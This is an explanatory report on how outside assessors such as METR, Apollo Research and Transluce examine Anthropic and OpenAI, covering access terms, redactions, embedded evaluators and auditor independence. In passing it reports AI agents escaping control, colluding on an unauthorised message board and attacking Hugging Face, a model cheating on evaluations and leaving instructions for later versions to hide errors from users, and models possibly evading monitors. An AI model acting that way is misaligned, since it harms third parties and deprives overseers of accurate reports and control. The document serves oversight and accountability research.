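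**October 2025.** Anthropic argued in a pilot report that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks from the first official draft, on 20 August, to publication. Anthropic gave METR the full report, a critical review by one of its own teams, sample data from its tests for misaligned behaviour, and the internal evidence behind an earlier ruling on the model's autonomy. It also let METR discuss with Apollo Research what Apollo had seen in an early version of the model.

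The checklist was useful on one point. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for what it writes may learn to keep bad intentions out of the text. METR asked for details, which a reviewer without access to non-public information would have had no reason to do. Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

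METR tried to check Anthropic's answers against what employees believed by asking to interview staff who had not seen those answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistency, though a single interview is a weak check. METR also could not directly verify the estimates it received of how much computing power had gone into the model.

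Anthropic also asked METR to judge its redactions. METR considered how much the company had removed, whether the stated reasons were good, whether secrecy was worth the loss of transparency, and whether any removed passage affected METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions reasonable on balance. After METR objected that readers needed to know how the models differed from earlier ones, Anthropic added an explanation. METR agreed with the main conclusion but kept three significant and nine minor criticisms, down from six and seventeen in an earlier draft. Brundage and colleagues placed this review at their lowest level of assurance.

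**March 2026.** The next review, of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, was faster. Anthropic shared a draft on 11 February, and METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points and sent back a draft review two weeks later. On 3 March Anthropic returned a revised report, and METR dropped two significant and six minor criticisms from its review. METR (2026) published both versions of the review and advised readers to use the first, since it covers the report as METR originally received it. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Relying on public use to support a safety argument is awkward, because that evidence doesn't exist before a release.

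Anthropic had two kinds of control over this publication, as METR (2026) explains in an appendix. It could redact sensitive information, and METR could then say that it had done so. Anthropic used this power once, and METR reworded a minor criticism to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic could also veto the whole review, but it let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so if it had used the veto, people would at least have asked what happened to the review.

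**May 2026.** The third review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 could not replace its researchers rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR obtained the questionnaire, and its review strongly criticizes the survey. The lowest option for the likelihood that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months was "<50% chance", so a reassuring answer could mean anything from 0% to just under 50%. Employees learned from the title and introduction that the survey would help decide whether the model had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic contacted only the five employees whose first answers were more worrying to clarify what they meant.

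Anthropic had reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but it told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR therefore called the published sentence inaccurate and offered a more accurate one, in which one participant gave no direct answer and the other fifteen, after the follow-up, put the chance below 50%. Anthropic was to correct its report. METR then wrote an updated review that omits the criticism in anticipation of the correction, and again published the original alongside it. When the reviews appeared, METR still described the corrected text as expected. A reader who finds only the updated review won't learn from its main text that Anthropic had miscounted, so a record of the episode should list the original review, the updated review and Anthropic's eventual correction separately.

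METR accepted that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports that the model had automated any important field of research. Anthropic still had a veto, though it made no redactions. Anthropic's decision to let METR publish this verdict is good evidence that it tolerates criticism, but it would be better evidence of accountability if Anthropic had not been free to refuse.

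### Four companies at once

Each of these engagements covered a particular model or document, usually one the company had released or was about to release. In late 2025 METR planned to assess each company as a whole and to repeat the assessment periodically. The first resulting report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), appeared in May, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It examined whether AI agents that these companies used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without anyone's knowledge or permission.

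The process had several stages:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including raw chains of thought. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March.
2. Each company also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its capabilities were improving.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
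4. Each company decided which pieces of its non-public information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote the public report, using the approved information together with its own tests and public sources.
6. A week before publication METR sent the companies a courtesy draft. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments, but did not ask for approval.

METR's lawyers, in Neal & Leroy (2026), describe negotiating the agreements as part of launching the pilot. The pilot's most important advance was in those agreements, which gave none of the four companies the right to approve the public report. The companies controlled their own information, but METR decided what to conclude from it. The assessment also covered models that only the companies' staff could use, so the companies couldn't limit it to finished products. METR said this arrangement gave it more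 direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier engagements had.

METR also stated that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any company could leave for any reason, without public notice, until it approved the release of its information. All four named companies stayed, but a fifth could have left after disliking its private report, and the published report would look the same. In a disclosure record, the list of participants therefore can't be treated as a list of every company METR approached or examined.

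The redactions were also only partly visible. Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted this only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It said that several interesting details were redacted without a note. The report opens by stating that, apart from the noted exceptions, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. That statement is useful to readers who trust METR's judgement, but it doesn't show how much each company held back.

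METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it contested redactions only when it felt strongly about them. It attributed some of these choices to its need for good working relationships with the companies. The report is therefore better evidence about the industry than about any single company. METR also took part in a separate embedded exercise at Anthropic, outside the common procedure, and used some of the findings.

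### Deep access, with approval

A month later, in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR deep access to a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for an evaluation, but kept control of what METR published. METR received the final version, a version without the usual guardrails, and raw chains of thought. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its coding software and updated its answers to questions from the Frontier Risk Report. It also told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company.

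OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post. METR understood informally that the team was checking for secrets, and said that METR did not change any conclusions or soften anything because of the review. METR could publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that drew on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

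OpenAI does not seem to have used its right to hide embarrassing results. METR reported that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. The cheating also made METR's main measurement, the time horizon, unreliable. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR got about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding those runs gave 71 hours, with an error range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust.

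The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and the Frontier Risk Report used some of the same kinds of access, including raw chains of thought and the questionnaire. They differ mainly in that one report needed the company's permission and the other did not. A scale that measures only depth of access would miss this difference and rank them close together. METR also concluded that outsiders can't tell from an ordinary pre-release test whether a model has merely learned to evade the company's monitoring. To establish that, they need access to the company's internal systems.

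### Inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test got out of control. They found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to examine what the agents had done. METR sent two employees and Redwood sent one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

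The initial plan allowed the assessors two days at OpenAI's offices, at the end of July. They found gaps in their data, and OpenAI invited them back for two more two-day visits, on 5 and 15 August. At first the assessors had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. By the end they had about 1,300, with raw chains of thought, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that sent them, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

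The assessors also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated that model and closed it to its own researchers too. Because the assessors had only six days to review many long transcripts, they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI provided. Other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR found errors in the agents' analysis and could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

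OpenAI and the assessors agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI requested the seventh, about whether the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded questions about whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. OpenAI also set the dates, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives as 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed period began on 26 June, although virtually all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. On either account, the inquiry did not extend to the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July.

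OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. It limited quotations from the chains of thought to thirty. The private report had more than a hundred, and METR paraphrased some of those left out. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the assessors changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In the October 2025 review of Anthropic's report and the June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said that the company's review had changed neither METR's conclusions nor its tone. This time, METR said only that it stood by its substantive claims and conclusions.

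In comments on the forum LessWrong about *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader argued that nobody should call the work independent under these terms, because OpenAI could cut the text and choose whom to invite next time. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the assessors return. Both points are right. The report is detailed and probably reliable on what the agents did during one week in July, but it could barely address whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack or stopped it sooner, because the company had ruled those questions out.

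OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that METR and Redwood conducted a third-party assessment of the models' behaviour, which informed the company's analysis. METR had not seen the report before publication and had not agreed to confirm its claims, so the outside inquiry doesn't verify OpenAI's account, even though the two appeared together.

At the same time, METR and Redwood were trying a different arrangement at OpenAI, where each had one researcher studying the company's internal systems from 21 July to 11 August, according to CNA. The researchers could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI and agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on 22 October.

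OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and this time the assessors could not decide on their own to disclose what it had redacted. The pilot gave outsiders a closer view of the company than most earlier engagements had, but the public was less able to tell what was missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future. When the summary appeared, companies were already setting up that autumn's longer embedded assessments.

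### The engagements side by side

| Engagement | Who went in | What they could see | How long | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude pilots, 2023 | METR | For GPT-4, early versions without fine-tuning | Not stated | The companies; METR had no right to disclose |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR; Apollo Research separately | Models before release | "Relatively short" for METR | OpenAI's usual terms required its approval |
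| Biological safeguards, 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Prototypes, helpful-only models, internal policy, monitors' reasoning | May to August | OpenAI published the account |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Early access, then the released product | Not stated | OpenAI published the account |
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, 2025 | METR | Full report, internal evidence, checklist answers, one interview | About 10 weeks | Anthropic reviewed the text and changed nothing |
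| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 sabotage report, 2026 | METR | Full report, answers to questions | About 4 weeks | Anthropic could redact or veto; one rewording |
| Anthropic's automated research section, 2026 | METR | Supplementary evidence, survey questions | About 7 weeks to final drafts | Anthropic could redact or veto; did neither |
| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | METR at four companies | Best internal models, chains of thought, non-public information | 4-week assessment window | METR; companies controlled their own non-public facts |
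| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Final and guardrail-free versions, chains of thought, incidents | Not stated | OpenAI had to approve |
| Hugging Face inquiry, 2026 | METR and Redwood Research | About 1,300 transcripts, messages, nine researchers | 6 days on site | OpenAI could redact; METR could flag important cuts |
| Pilot inside OpenAI, 2026 | METR and Redwood Research | Internal code, documents, some staff | 3 weeks | Broad summary only; OpenAI could redact without notice |

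## What do embedded assessors get at each company?

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI briefly let outsiders work on its premises. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders much more access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators as a way of checking that developers follow their stated safety practices. He made the pledge on 12 September while calling on the industry to slow the pace of progress, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed the same day. He promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers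 worry it won't be enough* (2026).

"Employee-like" access is vague unless the type of employee is specified. Charnock, who also led the work on Access Levels, and colleagues compare the assessor with staff who do similar risk assessments, or with senior alignment researchers, who try to make models behave as their developers intend. On that reading, an embedded assessor can read internal records, use internal tools and question the people responsible, usually in the company's offices.

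Embedding assessors inside a company matters because some dangers depend on how the company works as well as on what its models can do. An assessor with white-box access to a model could study it for months without learning whether the company's monitoring software covers its most powerful agents, or whether anyone reads the alerts. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer.

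Working on site also addresses part of the security objection to deep access, since sensitive material can stay in the building. But assessors will come across secrets they never asked about, which creates another risk. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting assessors, supervising their work, and making them wait before they take certain other jobs.

The pledges left the terms to negotiation. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that within a week, a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for embedding evaluators at the two companies. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that both companies sought significant control over what assessors could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, though a person familiar with the talks said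 Anthropic became more open over time. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day.

### METR inside Anthropic

Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This could be as valuable as the laptops, because staff can mention problems that an assessor might not have thought to look for in the company's records.

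The assessors still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, meaning the design of the network. Not knowing the architecture could get in the way of a safety assessment. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, for example, its chain of thought would be a poorer guide to what it was doing. Anthropic withholds architectural details because it worries that the assessors may also work for its competitors. According to Clubic, it says it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when the matter really warrants it. The six assessors' work is also closed to the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

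METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. These rights are a clear advance on the reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in March and May 2026, which the company could have blocked. METR's November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is an early example of what outsiders can now tell the public.

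The right to contest a redaction has limits. If, for example, Anthropic removes the figures behind a claim about its monitoring and METR calls the removal unjustified, readers know that the two disagree and roughly what about, but they can't judge who is right. No outside party is responsible for settling the dispute, so the arrangement relies on Anthropic not wanting many such objections on record.

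In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. Assessors who see the information can instead publish reasoned conclusions about the risks. Anthropic wants them to have expertise, independence, deep access and freedom to publish, and it compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. It concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner has state authority and doesn't need the bank's goodwill to stay, while METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic let it in.

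### Anthropic's three tiers

METR's rights do not extend to Anthropic's other assessors. The company is developing three tiers of access, and METR is so far the only assessor in the highest.

Assessors in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, the nonprofit concerned with pandemics, which published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

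Second-tier assessors receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the assessors can challenge them in public. Third-tier assessors have much the same publication rights and also get employee-like access. Reuters does not name any second-tier assessors. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, on model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents attacked in July.

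The tiers make Anthropic's terms easier to misread. For example, the statement that "independent evaluators at Anthropic can publish without a veto" is true of METR but not of SecureBio, whose terms resemble those of older engagements. The difference may be justified, since a full account of a biological weapons test could itself be dangerous. But narrow redactions could also address that danger, and requiring Anthropic's approval gives the company control over conclusions as well as hazardous details.

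### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It said that assessors would get access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Across the programme, these resources include versions of models saved during training, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems and discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible. No single assessor gets all of them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the announcements in enough detail to describe each assessor's access separately.

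**Apollo Research** has the fullest published terms. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months, though Apollo did not say when they would start, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. They will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion, and whether OpenAI would notice. The work is organised around four claims:

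1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong evaluations and adversarial testing do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Much of the argument depends on the fourth claim. If a model can subvert without leaving any recognisable trace in its reasoning, finding no attempts in tests or daily use is only weak evidence that there were none. Assessing the first claim requires material that outsiders rarely see. Apollo will get code, data and results from reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for some outcomes and not others), along with the model's reasoning and the rewards it received. It can also question versions of the model saved partway through training. OpenAI has already found one reason to examine training, which is that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving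 instructions during its own training that advised later versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo had tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage before this agreement. Apollo can now look for the causes of such behaviour in the training process. Its access covers only the agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

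Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its findings and a reader's ability to judge them. For example, Apollo could report that a certain kind of training had rewarded subversion but have to omit the examples that persuaded it. These terms are still better than those in the contracts OpenAI described in November 2025, which required OpenAI's approval to publish.

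**METR** has a much smaller role at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities. It can sample saved versions of the model, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and records from misalignment monitoring systems. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. METR's proposal for such work includes analysing a developer's internal incidents and examining whether training may suppress evidence of worse problems. A fault that arose in a smaller run, or only after staff began using a model, would fall outside the agreed scope.

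ITPro reported that METR would run two assessments, but only the first is settled. The second would examine OpenAI's monitoring, following an exercise in which METR stress-tested that monitoring. The parties had agreed to the second assessment only "preliminarily" because they had not yet settled its scope, so a log of outside assessments should list it as planned.

**Transluce** will assess OpenAI's own alignment tests, particularly their quality and what they fail to cover. It gets selected models (including unreleased ones), the tests and their results, data on model behaviour, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough. The work lasts six weeks. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight more weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would see more models and learn how test results affect release decisions.

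Transluce can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model, and a discovery about the next internal model could be what the public would most want to know.

**Goodfire**, a company that studies what happens inside neural networks, will place researchers at OpenAI and use its own software to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. OpenAI named its own researchers as the primary audience. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns as the work progresses, but the published accounts don't state how large its team is or how long the work will last. Its task is close to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, in which an outsider contributes expertise. This may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is not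 a good reason to count Goodfire among the assessors who check the company's claims.

### What an employee says in conversation

Apollo has accepted an unusual rule that bars it from publishing anything based on a discussion with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

If an engineer tells Apollo, for example, that a team switched off a monitor for a week because it was slowing down a training run, Apollo can search the monitoring records. If they show the gap, Apollo has established the fact for itself and can report it, subject to any redactions. If Apollo can't see the relevant records, it can ask OpenAI to attest that the engineer's account is true. If OpenAI does so, Apollo can publish the account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat the account.

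The rule is defensible because employees can be wrong or know only part of a story, and a company shouldn't have to answer in public for a remark nobody has checked. A formal statement is also more useful to readers than an anonymous one, because they can hold OpenAI to it later.

Assessors have difficulty with matters that leave few records, such as why managers overruled an objection or whether a team felt able to delay a release. They may be unable to confirm an account of such matters independently, and OpenAI then decides whether the account can be published. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR tried to use interviews with employees to check the company's formal answers. Apollo's rule gives the formal answer priority over the employee's.

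OpenAI also chooses which employees can talk to Apollo, though Apollo can suggest names. If someone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reported. Under these terms, an employee can't complain about the company to the assessors privately, which METR's proposal for private interviews was meant to allow.

### The two companies side by side

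The Anthropic column below covers only METR's terms, while the OpenAI column covers all four agreements. "Not reported" means the published accounts don't settle the point.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's commitment | Apollo: 4 months. Transluce: 6 weeks, with about 8 more intended. METR and Goodfire: not reported |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices; no customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Apollo: four claims about subversion. METR: the largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce: alignment tests. Goodfire: training runs |
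| Internal messages | Not reported separately; systems access roughly matches that of risk assessment staff | No access to Slack, the company's messaging tool |
| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as with a colleague | Apollo and Transluce: staff whom OpenAI has approved. METR and Goodfire: not reported |
| Approval of text | No veto; redactions in narrow categories | Apollo: own conclusions, with redactions and the attestation rule. Transluce: nothing public about internal-only models. METR and Goodfire: not reported |
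| Right to disclose redactions | Yes, and to dispute them | Apollo: yes, and to explain their effect. Others: not reported |

METR has very different access at the two companies. It can look into incidents and everyday practice at Anthropic, but at OpenAI it can examine one training run. Its name on both lists therefore doesn't mean that the companies receive equal scrutiny.

Charnock and colleagues published independent recommendations before either company had settled its terms. They call for continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Assessors should get any further information they request unless the company gives them a specific reason for refusing. The company should have only a narrow right to redact, and the assessor should say which redactions are material to the conclusions. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to these recommendations on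 duration and redaction. OpenAI's fixed periods do not, although Charnock and colleagues accept periodic reviews as a temporary measure where continuous assessment isn't yet feasible.

They also name three subjects that every embedded assessment should cover: how the company monitors its internal agents, what restrictions it places on them, and whether its models are aligned. OpenAI's agreements deal mostly with alignment, and partly with monitoring through Apollo's work on detection. As OpenAI described them, none of the four tasks mainly tests whether agents can break out of their restrictions. This is the oddest gap in the programme, because agents did break out in July. METR's broad remit at Anthropic could cover all three subjects, but only its reports will show how thoroughly it examines each.

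Publication is also too slow for some discoveries. An assessor who finds that a model is already evading its monitors needs to immediately tell someone who has the power to act. Charnock and colleagues propose making a senior employee responsible for the company's response and sending serious or unresolved concerns to an oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If those bodies fail to deal with a particularly serious concern, it should eventually go to a government.

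### Has OpenAI kept Altman's pledge?

Many AI safety researchers immediately said it had not. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed really able to talk to employees. Von Arx considered interviews important because employees can point out what an assessor has missed, and called the lack of access to Slack a glaring omission. Internal messages are hard to replace with documents the company selects, because the messages show what staff tell one another when no assessor is asking questions.

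Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could in many cases approve the individual members of the research teams and the staff they met, and that it set different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but the article's main complaints rest on terms that OpenAI and the assessors have published. The complaint about different terms is the weakest, because Transluce needs different records to judge a set of tests than METR needs to study a training run, and Anthropic also treats its assessors differently from one another. However, no assessor at OpenAI has the broad access that METR has at Anthropic.

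Mowshowitz's more damaging point is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this was Amodei's stated reason for embedding evaluators, and it is the part of the work closest to an audit. Apollo will verify specific claims about models, and Transluce will evaluate tests. Transluce's second assessment may come closer because it would look at how results inform releases, but it is only planned.

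OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet. It expects to deepen the relationships and share what it learns so that the industry can establish good practice. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and said it covers some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

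Parts of this reply are persuasive. Apollo's access to training records is deep in the ordinary sense, and OpenAI called the agreements a first phase. Nathan Calvin criticized METR's narrow scope but considered all four collaborations reasonable if better ones follow. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily brought in credible partners.

The lack of a standard doesn't explain why OpenAI's terms fell short of Altman's promise, however. Altman could have waited for a standard before offering "employee-like access", and by November OpenAI had Anthropic's arrangement and METR's proposals to work from. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalled asking colleagues why they were still haggling with assessors over small improvements in access when Altman had already made a public commitment, and said nobody had a good answer.

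OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, which call for independent assessments of its safety controls. The agreements may well satisfy the Accord, but the terms announced in November do not give anyone the same access as an employee, so they do not fulfil Altman's September pledge. Longer engagements with wider access to staff and messages could still fulfil it.

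### Other developers

Charnock and colleagues note that leaders of two other companies, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, have expressed general support for embedded assessment. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the Accord with Anthropic and OpenAI, agreeing to independent evaluations. But an independent evaluation can be done entirely from outside, so signing doesn't commit a company to giving assessors office space or access to its internal systems.

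Several of these developers have also worked with assessors in narrower ways. Google and Meta took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report in early 2026, and Apollo Research lists an assessment of Meta's model Muse Spark from May. METR names xAI among the companies that have given it access and tokens, the units of text in which developers measure use of their models. None of METR's partnership reports up to September was about an xAI model. A company can therefore help an assessor without any public assessment of its own models, and free use of a model may simply support the assessor's general research.

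These earlier projects don't establish what Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft or Amazon have granted to embedded assessors since September. The same is true of the leading Chinese developers, some of whose models METR has tested without the developers' involvement. In a comparison with Anthropic and OpenAI, the right entry for each of these companies is "unknown". Entering "none" would require a thorough search of company and assessor announcements, and entering "refused" would require evidence that the company had turned down a request for access.

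## Can assessors be independent of the companies they examine?

METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and SecureBio examine frontier developers by invitation. A developer can influence an assessor by choosing who does the work, paying for it, deciding whether the assessor gets access again, or controlling what the assessor publishes. Any of these can bias a report even if every sentence in it is true, so a reader can't find the bias by checking the sentences.

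Suppose four honest assessors each have a different test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the model would pass only the easiest one. A company that knows their methods can pick the assessor with the easiest test and will get an accurate report of a reassuring result. Even a company that doesn't intend this will end up with lenient assessors if it keeps inviting back the ones it found reasonable and drops the ones it found difficult.

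Payment mostly affects assessors' judgement. They constantly have to decide whether an odd result deserves another week of work, or whether a failure came from the model or the test, and they can sincerely resolve such doubts in favour of the client who pays them. Other financial interests can have the same effect. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that assessors who once worked at an AI company may still hold shares in it, and that others may later take jobs at companies they have evaluated.

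Companies can influence even assessors who take no money from them by controlling future access, because assessors who study unreleased models have little to study if the companies stop supplying the models. METR acknowledged this pressure in its Frontier Risk Report, where its need for good relations with the companies affected which redactions it contested.

A company that controls publication can cut evidence or hold back a report. It can also influence a report without doing either, because an assessor who expects the company's lawyers to read the draft may write a milder one. The assessor can then truthfully tell readers that the company's review changed nothing.

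### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when the audited company loses most of its influence over the auditor. They worked for two years with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an Indian state where factories with high pollution potential must submit an environmental audit every year. Under the usual system, the factory hires and pays its own auditor. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the factory and the regulator.

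The audit system had strict rules. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false readings. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while auditing a textile factory, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

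The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues assigned 233 of them at random to a new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool of money paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
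- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The other 240 factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at a sample of these factories, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

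Under the old system, auditors reported many false readings. For airborne particles from boilers, they reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 59% of the factories above the limit and only 19% in that band. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was complying. The new system cut such false readings by about 80%.

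Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. The bias in Gujarat shrank considerably when the terms of the work changed, which bears on an older argument, cited by Duflo and colleagues, that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Some bias remained under the new system, where auditors put 39% of factories in the suspicious band for airborne particles, compared with 14% in the engineers' readings.

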